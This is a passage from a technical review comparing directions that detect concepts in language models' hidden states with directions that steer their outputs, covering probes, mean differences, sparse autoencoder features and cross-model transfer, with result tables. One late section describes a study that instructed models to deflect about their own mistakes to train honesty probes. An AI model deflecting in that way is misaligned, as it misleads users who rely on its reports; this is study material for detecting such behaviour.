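Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten layers in each model. The best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference than the best reading direction did in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the two ranges overlapped in four of those 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference does not steer at all.

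Classification and steering performance also change differently with depth. From layer 12 of LLaMA onward, the best AUROC for truthfulness stays between 0.94 and 0.96, but the effect of steering along the mean difference falls from 0.333 nats at layer 14 to 0.011 at layer 28, even though the side-effect budget is larger at layer 28.

The order also holds at other side-effect budgets. For budgets from a quarter to four times the original, the best steering direction still lies at 3τ or beyond in all six cases. This check reuses the saved curves and has no error bars.

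In another test, Sadeghi and Becker rotated the hidden state toward the direction instead of adding a vector, with a gate that reduces the rotation for some hidden states. In the four cases where the rotation reached the budget, the best directions for steering were again closer to the mean difference than the best directions for reading. With rotation, intermediate directions beat the mean difference for truthfulness by 73% in LLaMA and 40% in Qwen. But for those directions the gate opened further on the task texts than on the neutral sentences, so an equal side effect on the neutral sentences allowed a larger rotation on the task texts. Comparing directions at an equal side effect on neutral sentences is therefore fair only if the intervention acts similarly on both kinds of text.

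The study has other limits. Sadeghi and Becker measure divergence on only one next token per sentence, and not on the task prompts or longer generated text. They compute the truthfulness directions on some questions and test them on others from the same dataset, so a gain may come partly from fitting that dataset. They test steering along the whole series for only two concepts, and larger models may behave differently.

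### Why steering peaks where it does

The simple prediction mentioned earlier, which counts only the part of a push along the mean difference, explains most of the steering curve. It gives the effect of w_λ, relative to that of the mean difference, as:

relative effect ≈ (strength of w_λ / strength of Δμ) × cos(w_λ, Δμ)

The probe direction and the mean difference are each applied at the strength that reaches the side-effect budget. The calculation therefore needs only the angles, the side-effect measurements, and the steering effect of the mean difference.

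Near the probe end, the cosine is less than a half, and the push can be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong before it reaches the budget, which does not make up for the angle. Further along the series, the extra strength more than makes up for the angle. Turning down the noisiest components barely changes the angle but makes the push less disruptive, so it can be stronger. For truthfulness in Qwen at 100τ, the predicted relative effect is 1.11 and the measured effect is 1.12.

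Across the six cases, the predicted and measured curves have correlations between 0.91 and 1.00, but the sizes are sometimes wrong:

| Concept | Model | λ = τ, predicted / measured | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 1.11 / 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 1.07 | 0.58 / 1.03 |
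| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 1.21 | 1.12 / 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.63 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 1.42 | 1.19 / 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.27 | 0.86 / 1.16 |

For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, the intermediate directions steer better than predicted, so the part of the push perpendicular to the mean difference must also steer. In Gemma, the prediction is too low almost everywhere. The mean difference there has a large component that helps with neither classification nor steering, and this lowers the mean difference's cosine with every other direction.

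Luo and colleagues found a similar link between angle and effect when they steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They built 320 imitation mean differences by reversing randomly chosen pairs of examples before averaging. At an equal side effect, the rank correlation between a direction's effect and its cosine with the real mean difference was 0.94. Four imitations had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

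But a direction can change the behaviour a good deal without pointing toward the mean difference. Luo and colleagues also tried 320 random directions, almost perpendicular to the mean difference, and one in twenty had more than 55% of its effect.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran a comparable sweep for a numerical label instead of a yes-or-no concept. They fitted linear regressions that predict a person's year of birth from Llama-2-7B's hidden state at the end of the name. Raising the penalty λ on the weights turns the direction from the ordinary least-squares solution toward the covariance between the hidden state and the birth year, which is the numerical counterpart of the mean difference.

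To steer, they replaced one person's component along the direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. As λ increased, the error in reading the year rose steadily, while the steering error fell and then rose. Without a penalty, the steering error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention, and at the best λ it was 7.1. A direction trained directly on the result of the swap reached 6.4.

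However, the swap does not equalise the side effect. The hidden states vary about 13 times less along the unpenalised direction than along the best one, so the swap also moves them about 13 times less. This smaller movement may explain some of the failure. The unpenalised regression was also less accurate on new names, with an error of 0.38 on a held-out fifth, against 0.28. Emneby and colleagues got a cleaner result on a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, where the unpenalised regression was about ten times more accurate on new sequences but still had almost no steering effect.

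Their best λ for birth year also shows that the range from 10τ to 316τ does not suit every case. This λ adds 1.25 to the variance along each axis. One axis of these hidden states has a variance of 25,570, so the average variance over all 4,096 dimensions is at least 6.2, and the best λ is at most a fifth of that average.

### Where the vector comes from and where it goes

In the main experiment, Sadeghi and Becker read sentiment from the first 120 words of a review but steered at the end of a much shorter prompt. To control for this difference, they also computed the sentiment directions from the steering prompts, at the token where steering begins. For truthfulness, they used the same question-and-answer format for reading and steering, and removed an instruction to give literal, cautious answers.

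| Concept | Model | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at the chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | τ–3τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ–3τ | 100τ | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 3τ–10τ | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 32τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ–10τ | 32τ–316τ | 0.34 | 1.31 |
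| Sentiment | Gemma | 3τ | 10τ–Δμ | 0.54 | 0.99 |

Directions closer to the mean difference still work better for steering in all six cases. But the advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment disappears in LLaMA and Gemma and shrinks from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The effect of the λ = τ direction on sentiment falls from 76 to 100% of the mean difference's effect to 22 to 54%.

One reason may be that the mean difference became a better steering vector once it came from the right texts. The effect of a small push grows roughly with the square root of its side effect, so dividing the effect by that square root gives a rough measure of efficiency. By this measure, the mean difference for sentiment improved from about 21 to 37 in LLaMA and from 14 to 16 in Gemma. It fell from 12 to 9 in Qwen, the only model that kept a clear gain from an intermediate direction. The control also shortened the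 texts, which may have contributed to these changes along with the change of position.

The truthfulness result in Gemma is a different kind of exception. Without the instruction, the effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, and the direction at λ = τ, one of the best for reading, steered 30% better than the mean difference. The ratios in that row are high mostly because the mean difference steered weakly.

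Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, show the effect of token position without using the mean difference. Their prototype, TalkTuner, displays a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as inferred by probes on LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, and lets the user change these values. They trained two sets of logistic-regression probes in the same way, but on hidden states at different tokens.

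For the reading probes, they appended the sentence "I think the age of this user is" (or the same sentence for gender or another attribute) to the conversation and used its last token. For the control probes, they used the last token of the user's message, from which the model starts answering the request.

To compare the two, they asked the model 30 questions per attribute and steered it toward opposite groups, such as adolescents and older adults. GPT-4 then judged which answer suited which group, so guessing would be right half the time. Both sets of steering vectors had the same length.

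| Attribute | Reading accuracy, reading probe | Reading accuracy, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The reading probes were slightly more accurate than the control probes on all four attributes but steered worse on all four, failing on 15 of the 120 questions compared with 3 for the control probes. The answers also differed in ways that the success rate doesn't measure. When a user asked for car recommendations, steering toward high socioeconomic status with the reading probe produced luxury brands but left the greeting unchanged, while the control probe also made the greeting more formal.

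One explanation Chen and colleagues offer is that the control probes learned from hidden states containing many different requests, while the reading probes learned from hidden states all prepared for one narrow task. They also suggest that steering along the reading probe moves the hidden states outside their usual range. Here too, pushes of equal length need not have equal side effects, and the team seems to have chosen the strength and layers using the control probes, which may have favoured those probes. Even so, the reading probes' slightly higher accuracy, which came from a better reading position, did not make them better for steering.

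Position also matters for reading. The AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10 when Sadeghi and Becker used directions computed at the last token to score every token of a text and kept the highest score.

### Moving a direction to another model

The difference between reading and steering also affects how a direction carries over from one model to another. The two models' hidden states have different axes and often different numbers of entries, so a vector from model A means nothing in model B without a translation. Sadeghi and Becker fit a linear map on neutral texts that both models have read:

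h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Steering changes the hidden state of A by some vector δ. The corresponding change in B is Mδ, because the constant b cancels. A probe, however, is a rule for turning a hidden state into a score, and to apply it in B one has to express B's hidden state in A's terms first. With a reverse map N, so that h_A ≈ N h_B + b′, the score becomes:

w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + constant

The steering vector thus goes through the forward map, and the probe through the transpose of the reverse map.

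Suppose that B stores the same two numbers as A but doubles the first, so that (x, y) in A becomes (2x, y) in B. A push of (1, 1) in A then becomes (2, 1) in B. A probe that adds x and y has weights (1, 1) in A, but in B it must halve the first number, so its weights become (0.5, 1). The push and the probe weights are the same vector in A but point 37° apart in B.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had used these two rules to move sparse autoencoders between models of the same family. They also moved probes between two small Pythia models with little loss. Their steering vectors for the language of the answer transferred between two Gemma models well for some languages and poorly for others. Because they tested probes and steering vectors on different model pairs, their results do not show which of the two transfers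 better.

Sadeghi and Becker transferred both the probe and the mean difference between the same three models, in all six ordered pairs and for both concepts. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference had 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of the 12 cases.

The two percentages measure different things, and AUROC makes losses look small near its maximum. A probe that falls from 0.96 to 0.89 keeps 85% of its above-chance AUROC, but the gap between the classes shrinks from about 2.5 to 1.7 standard deviations, a loss of 30%. Measured by this gap, the transferred probes keep 65 to 79%, and they lead in 9 of 12 cases. However, 9 of the 12 cases are inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The cases also overlap, since they all come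 from three models. For a third concept, whether a correct answer to a question is within the model's reach, probes kept 89 to 96% and steering vectors 30 to 79%.

Probes and mean differences are different kinds of object, and each loses most of its usefulness when moved between models by the other's rule. A truthfulness probe moved from LLaMA to Gemma keeps 89% of its above-chance AUROC under the probe rule but 10% under the steering rule. Gemma's mean difference, moved to LLaMA and Qwen, has 62 to 81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences under the steering rule and almost none under the probe rule.

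Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which account for 48 to 70% of the variation in the hidden states on new neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the concept texts. A transferred vector can work without resembling the target's own. The sentiment mean differences that Sadeghi and Becker moved into Gemma were nearly perpendicular to Gemma's mean difference or pointed slightly away from it, but they still had about 70% of its effect. Gemma's own sentiment vector classifies sentiment only slightly better than chance, so most of its length probably has little to do with sentiment.

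## Directions that detect a concept and directions that change the output

Sentiment vectors from other models steered Gemma even though they were nearly perpendicular to Gemma's own mean difference. A probe and the mean difference are computed from the same labelled texts, and the within-class covariance explains why their directions differ. But the covariance doesn't show how later layers respond when a vector is added to the hidden state. Those layers may respond mostly to a part of the hidden state that differs little between texts with the concept and texts without it.

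### From a push to the output

Take a model with 32 layers and a measure of its output s, such as the log-odds of "TRUE" against "FALSE". Adding a small vector δ to the hidden state after layer 10 changes the input of layer 11. Layer 11 turns this into a change in its own output of roughly J₁₁δ, where the matrix J₁₁ holds the slopes of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. Each later layer does the same, and a final set of slopes u converts the last hidden state into s. For a small push:

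change in s ≈ u·(J₃₂ ⋯ J₁₂J₁₁δ) = g·δ

The vector g is the gradient of s at layer 10. It includes the effects of the push that attention carries to later tokens. The weights r represented g in the section on classifiers, which used a simple model of a later layer.

The mean difference depends on what the first ten layers write into the hidden state, and g depends on how the other 22 layers respond to it, so the two vectors need not point the same way. Training encourages some agreement, because information improves the model's predictions only if later layers use it. But a hidden state also holds traces of the input words, by-products of earlier steps and information for other tasks, and any of these may separate the two classes well.

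Suppose a hidden state has three entries, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. True and false statements differ on average by (2, 0, 0.2). Because the spread is equal in all directions, the probe and the mean difference point in the same direction, which detects truth with an AUROC of 0.92. Suppose also that the later layers depend only on the third entry, so that g = (0, 0, 1). Moving the hidden state one unit along the mean difference then changes the output by 0.1. Moving it one unit along the third axis changes the output by 1, although that axis detects truth with an AUROC of only 0.56.

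As with r, the best small push of a given length is along g. But g depends on the hidden state and the measure, so it can differ from one text to the next, and a single steering vector is at best a compromise. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which extends the theory to models that control robots, therefore defines a steering vector for each input. The approximation also becomes inaccurate for large pushes, because the slopes change as the hidden state moves.

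### How far apart the two directions can be

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, combine both directions in one formula. They study swaps, in which a model runs on one input while part of its hidden state comes from another input. Let Δ be the difference between the two hidden states. Swapping the whole state changes the output by about g·Δ. Swapping only the component along a unit direction d moves the state by (d·Δ)d, so:

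effect of swapping along d ≈ (d·Δ)(d·g)

A direction therefore has a large effect only if it lies partly along the difference between the inputs and partly along the gradient.

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to g·Δ. If one direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the others together must move the output back. The largest effect belongs to the direction halfway between Δ and g. With an angle θ between Δ and g, that effect is larger than the whole state's by the factor

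(1 + cos θ) / (2 cos θ)

At θ = 0 the factor is 1, and no single direction can have more effect than the whole state.

In one test, Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped activations between positive and negative movie reviews at the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one step before the output. They trained a single direction so that swapping only the component along it would produce the other review's answer. This moved the log-odds of "terrible" against "great" 3.0 times as far as swapping the whole state did, and the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across six small models. If the trained directions reached the maximum possible effect, the formula implies that the direction separating the reviews and the direction that moves the answer were 78° apart in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 71° to 83° apart across the six models.

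Most of the extra effect comes from the training objective. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a larger change in the answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, most of the extra effect disappeared in tests on fourteen models. Similarly, for steering vectors trained on the model's output, such as those in AxBench, a larger effect shows that a vector lies closer to the gradient but is not evidence that it represents the concept more cleanly.

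### When the output responds to the wrong part

The part of a mean difference that changes the output can be small, and it may not be the part that carries the concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed mean differences from multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about three-quarters of the way through the layers.

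If option C stands for "expected" when the researchers compute the vector, steering toward "expected" raises the score of C, but this could be because of either the meaning or the letter. Gao and colleagues kept the vector fixed, reassigned the letters, and found that the vector mostly favoured the original letter. Under the original assignment, steering raised the target's log-likelihood by 4.63 relative to that of the option it was meant to replace. Under the five other assignments, this measure still rose by 3.00 to 4.13 for the original letters, while for the intended meanings it changed by between −0.97 and 2.18.

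They then computed the gradient of the preference for one letter over another on many training prompts and kept the few directions, at most 16, that covered most of these gradients. The part of the mean difference within this subspace had 15.4% of the vector's squared length, or 39% of its length, but kept 96.3% of its effect on the letters. If the effect grew in proportion to length, scaling this part up to the full length of the mean difference would give about 2.5 times the original effect.

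The mean difference was computed from prompts in which the model was about to choose a letter, so it contained both that choice and the judgment behind it. The result varied with the data, and on questions that rate actions as bad, okay or good, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. A gradient computed from option letters is also specific to letters, so steering along it may not change a free-text answer.

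### Measuring and intervening at the last layer

At the last layer, the gradient has a simple form, and Park and colleagues use it to define two separate directions for each concept. The model stores a vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary, the word's unembedding. If λ is the last hidden state, the probability of y as the next word is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

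λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

and their gradient is γ(queen) − γ(king). If the differences for "man" and "woman", "king" and "queen" and similar pairs all point the same way, their shared direction γ̄ measures the concept. For any such pair, the dot product λ·γ̄ gives the log-odds up to a positive factor.

The steering direction λ̄ has to meet a stricter condition. Adding it to the hidden state must raise the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds for any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word is English or French:

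λ̄·γ̄(gender) > 0 and λ̄·γ̄(French) = 0

As an example in two dimensions, let γ̄ be (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for French. A unit push along (1, 0) adds 1 to the log-odds for gender but also adds 0.6 to the log-odds for French. A unit push along (0.8, −0.6) adds 0.8 for gender and nothing for French. The direction that measures gender and the one that changes only gender are 37° apart.

Here the steering vector tilts to leave other words' odds unchanged, whereas in the earlier example about truth the classifier tilted to cancel a nuisance feature in the data. They differ because Park and colleagues take the measuring direction, γ̄, from the model's output weights rather than from a classifier. A probe trained on text could pick up accidental links between concepts, for instance if most of the French text were about men, and γ̄ would not include them.

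### The causal inner product

If we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix and every unembedding by the matrix that cancels it, the model's probabilities stay the same, but the angles given by the ordinary dot product can change. Training on next-word prediction therefore does not determine whether the vectors for gender and French are at right angles.

Park and colleagues settle it with the causal inner product, which puts such independent concepts at right angles by definition. The version they use is

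⟨γ̄, γ̄′⟩ = γ̄ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembeddings over the whole vocabulary. It converts a measuring direction into a steering direction:

λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄

If gender and French vary independently across the vocabulary with equal variance, the covariance in the example has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse of this matrix gives (1, −0.75), which points along (0.8, −0.6), as required. The causal inner product unifies the measuring and steering directions in the sense that they become the same vector when the unembeddings are multiplied by the square root of Cov(γ)⁻¹ and the hidden states by the inverse of that root. Without this transformation the two directions still differ, so the theory does not support steering with the unmodified measuring direction.

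The formula resembles the covariance-adjusted probe, Σ⁻¹Δμ, but it uses the covariance of the vocabulary instead of the hidden states, and the resulting direction is for steering rather than detecting a concept.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each concept has two values, and the output word reveals which one applies.
- For every concept, there are enough others that vary independently of it to span the whole space. LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 dimensions, so this means 4,095 other concepts.
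- For a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are statistically independent, or at least uncorrelated.

Even then, a family of inner products satisfies the definition. Park and colleagues choose the simplest and say they have no principle for picking it.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests its theory on a LLaMA-2 model with 27 concepts, such as singular and plural or English and French. For every concept except "thing and part", the differences between the vectors of paired words shared a direction. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the steering vector for gender made "queen" the most likely, and "king" dropped out of the top five. This did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

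Most pairs of unrelated concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. In thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the pattern is weak support for the theory. The successful steering is better evidence, but it concerns only single words at the last layer.

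### Encoders, decoders and two kinds of feature

Sparse autoencoders have the split between reading and writing built in. Each feature has an encoder vector e and a decoder vector d. Its activity on a hidden state is

a = σ(e·h + b)

where b is a constant and σ sets small values to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activity, plus a constant vector. Jørgensen and Hansen link this to the work of Haufe and colleagues on brain recordings: the encoder is a filter, which may have to cancel unrelated signals, and the decoder is a pattern. Steering therefore uses d.

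Using the decoder vector d does not remove the difficulty. Standard training optimizes for accurate reconstruction with few active features and does not use the model's later layers. The vector d can therefore accurately describe how a concept appears in the hidden state and still have a small dot product with the gradient.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sorted features by what they respond to and what they change. They multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the unembeddings and listed the 20 tokens that it promotes most. From this list they computed two scores:

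- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list.
- The output score is the rise in probability, weighted by rank, of the best-placed token on the list when the feature gets a strong push after the neutral words "In my experience,".

The input score needs only stored records of where the feature was active, while the output score requires running the model with the push.

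One feature at layer 8 of the smaller Gemma-2 model responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering moderately along it had no useful effect, and steering strongly made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering along it at the right strength led the model to continue "She saw" with a girl in the crowd whose "hair" was a mess.

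The "primary" example suggests why a good detector can be a poor steering vector. A hidden state partly records which word the model has just read, and the later layers use that to predict the next one. Steering toward "the current word is primary" therefore produces words that usually follow "primary". Arad and colleagues found the same tendency in the rare features that score high on both measures. For example, steering with one that promotes "contact" made the model write "lenses".

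They scored 100 random features in every layer of the two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the reverse was true, and in between both were low. Filtering out features with low output scores raised the number of listed tokens per steered text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4 at the strictest cut-off. Removing the same number of features at random did not help. Filtering also helped within the later layers, so the score does more than identify features from later layers. But the test is partly circular, because the selection and the test count the same tokens.

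### Choosing SAE features by their effect on the output

AxBench is a more independent test because a language model judges whether the answers contain the concept. The table shows steering scores on the larger Gemma-2 model. The three rerun rows are from Arad and colleagues, and the rest are from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
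| SAE, rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, measured against AxBench's scores. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the gain is a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, so most of the improvement at layer 31 came from changes in the evaluation.

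Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions, or unstable ratings from the language model that acts as judge, may explain the higher baseline. Their use of a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a different way of averaging could also have raised the scores. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer, whereas Arad and colleagues first average each rating over five answers and then take the harmonic mean of those averages. If one answer scores 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2, AxBench's method gives both a zero. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

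The filter also drops concepts, so the score of 0.546 covers only those whose feature passed the cut-off, whereas the mean difference and ReFT-r1 were tested on all 500. The comparison with the other methods is therefore much weaker evidence than the comparison between filtered and unfiltered features, which is sound evidence that output effect predicts steering, at least at layer 20.

Jørgensen and Hansen's Stack Exchange tests brought SAE steering close to AxBench's LoRA baseline at layers 17 and 32 of the same model. They used this same output score to filter features by their effect on the output, but performance fell only modestly when they removed the filter. Even without any information about the output, features chosen by how well their activity matched a tag steered better than random features. This is hard to reconcile with a sharp division between detecting and steering.

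The way each method selects features may explain the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen match features to tags by how often each feature is active in a post, which favours features that stay active throughout a text about baseball over those that respond to one word. A feature for a text's topic is more likely to affect the words that come next. AxBench's SAE-A, which did not improve steering, instead selected the features that best classified short generated texts. But Jørgensen and Hansen's method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well, so the result may depend on the autoencoder or the model.

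*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing features only by how strongly they are statistically linked to a behaviour is not the best way to steer. It reports that features similar to the probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. This again suggests that detection gives some information about steering, but not enough to choose the best feature.

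### Made-up countries and code fences

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports an especially wide gap between detecting and steering. It tests whether Gemma-2-2B separates real things from invented ones, and whether the direction that does so can stop the model from making up answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The study is small, with 20 to 55 questions in most conditions, and has not been peer reviewed.

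From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, and the mean-difference direction did equally well at its best. Yet the unsteered model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Adding the mean-difference direction reduced refusals, so the model made up more answers.

Galeone and colleagues also built two directions from the model's output weights. The detecting direction raises cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and lowers confident ones such as "The" or "Paris". It too separated real from invented almost perfectly. The refusal direction raises words such as "No" and "cannot" and lowers "Yes" and "The". The cosine between the detecting and refusal directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83°. The cosine between the mean difference and the refusal direction was −0.06. Unrelated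 directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

The cosine of 0.12 depends partly on the choice of words. Both lists of raised words contain "I" and both lists of lowered words contain "The", which pulls the directions together, while "It" is raised for one direction and lowered for the other. The cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, but Galeone and colleagues used the same word lists for all of them. According to Park and colleagues, training also leaves the ordinary cosine at the last layer undetermined.

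The detecting direction was also somewhat useful for steering. A strong push along it cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40% and caused no refusals on the 50 real questions. On 20 easier questions about invented things, the model refused 12 without steering, 17 with the detecting direction, and 16 with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detecting direction. It refused 18 when the detecting direction was turned 15° toward the refusal direction. The differences among these three directions could be due to chance.

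On new questions, the turned direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It caused one wrong refusal in 55 real questions. Steering clearly worked, but Galeone and colleagues did not test the unturned direction on the same questions, so the 15° turn may have contributed little to the gain.

The failure of the mean difference is more informative, because EleutherAI's worst-case argument guarantees that it pushes the right way if the model's output depends linearly on something that predicts the labels. Gemma's refusals do predict the labels, since it refuses some questions about invented things and answers those about real ones. So either the dependence must not be linear, or the guarantee must fail because the researchers computed the vector at the end of the question but added it while the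 model was writing its answer. The model's next-word predictions suggest that something else also influences the output. Near the output, the model gave about 99% probability to "Nor", the start of the invented name, and removing the detecting component barely changed this prediction.

For output format, by contrast, one direction both detected the format and changed it. When asked for data in JSON, a standard text format, Gemma always wrapped it in the marks that open and close a code block. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output weights of the opening mark from those of the left brace that begins plain JSON. The resulting direction separated wrapped from plain JSON, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the marks on all 32 test questions while leaving the answers correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

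This is unsurprising given the gradient account. The format depends on a single token, and the gradient of the difference between two tokens' logits at the last layer is the difference between their output weights, apart from a final rescaling. An admission of ignorance can begin with many different words, and it has to compete with the model's tendency to repeat the name in the question.

### Why the cosine does not predict steering

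Galeone and colleagues found that cosine similarity does not predict whether a detecting direction will steer the output. For both format and invented things, a detecting direction computed from hidden states was nearly perpendicular to the direction built from output weights. Format showed perfect alignment only when the same vector was used for both detecting and steering.

They also found that the mean difference and the direction from output weights both separated invented from real things almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was 0.11. When many directions classify equally well, the angle between a detecting direction and a steering vector depends on which detecting direction the researcher chooses.

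Differences in the cosine also did not predict how the models behaved. Without steering, Llama-3.2-1B (cosine 0.20) refused every question about invented things, Qwen-2.5-1.5B refused 40% of them, and Gemma made up most of its answers. The larger Gemma-2 model had nearly the same cosine as the smaller one, 0.13, but resisted the same kind of steering.

The two behaviours differed in how well the steering direction worked as a detector. For format, its AUROC was close to 1. For invented things, the refusal direction reached only about 0.7, although other directions in the same hidden states reached 1.000. Two behaviours are too few to establish a rule. The difference also doesn't make steering directions easier to find, since a researcher must find a direction that steers before checking whether it detects.

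## How the ranking changes with the concept, the data and the model

In most comparisons so far, the mean difference steered better than a classifier trained on the same texts. But in a few experiments from 2026, the two directions were almost the same. In others, a trained direction steered where the mean difference failed, or the ranking depended on how the researchers measured steering.

### When the two directions nearly coincide

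Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained logistic-regression probes on hidden states averaged over each reply from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, they told the model in a system prompt (a developer's instructions before the conversation) that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and instructed it either to report truthfully or to deflect. An affected user then asked about the mistake. For compassion, the model answered emotionally difficult messages either warmly or dismissively.

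The table gives the cosine between the probe direction and the mean difference, averaged over all layers, and the corresponding angle.

| Trait | Model | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Llama | 0.99 | 8° |
| Compassion | Qwen | 0.98 | 11° |
| Honesty | Llama | 0.94 | 20° |
| Honesty | Qwen | 0.80 | 37° |

If later layers respond only to the component of a steering vector along the mean difference, steering along the probe direction with a vector of the same length would lose 1 to 2% of the effect for compassion and 20% for honesty in Qwen. It would lose more than half at the cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 that Sadeghi and Becker measured between the two directions.

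Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower cosine for honesty in Qwen to the overlap between honest and dishonest replies, which makes the classifier turn its boundary to reduce mistakes. The formula for logistic regression shows how this can happen. With the usual penalty on the squared length of w, the trained weights satisfy

w ∝ Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

The sum is over the training examples, yᵢ is the label (1 or 0) and pᵢ is the probe's probability. Because training also fits the constant b, the errors yᵢ − pᵢ add up to zero. The probe direction is therefore the difference between two weighted averages, one for each class, in which the examples with the largest errors count most. With equal weights, the same formula gives the mean difference.

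Suppose the class averages are 10 units apart, and each weighted average lies within 1 unit of its class average. The probe can then tilt by at most 12°, or by at most 42° if the class averages are 3 units apart. This reasoning suits small datasets such as the 50 honesty scenarios. With unlimited Gaussian data, rare examples far from the centre get most of the weight, and the angle no longer depends on the distance between the classes.

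### What a penalty does to the steering direction

A strong penalty normally brings the probe close to the mean difference Δμ, but standardising the hidden states first can prevent this. This common step subtracts each entry's average and divides by its standard deviation s, so a strong penalty pulls the weights toward Δμ/s instead.

Dividing these weights by s again gives Δμ/s², the weights for reading ordinary hidden states, while multiplying them by s gives Δμ, the direction to add when steering those states. If the mean difference is (1, 5) and the standard deviations are 1 and 10, the reading weights are (1, 0.05), which is 76° from the mean difference. Adding the reading weights to the hidden state will therefore steer in a very different direction from the mean difference, however strong the penalty.

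### Steering with a probe close to the mean difference

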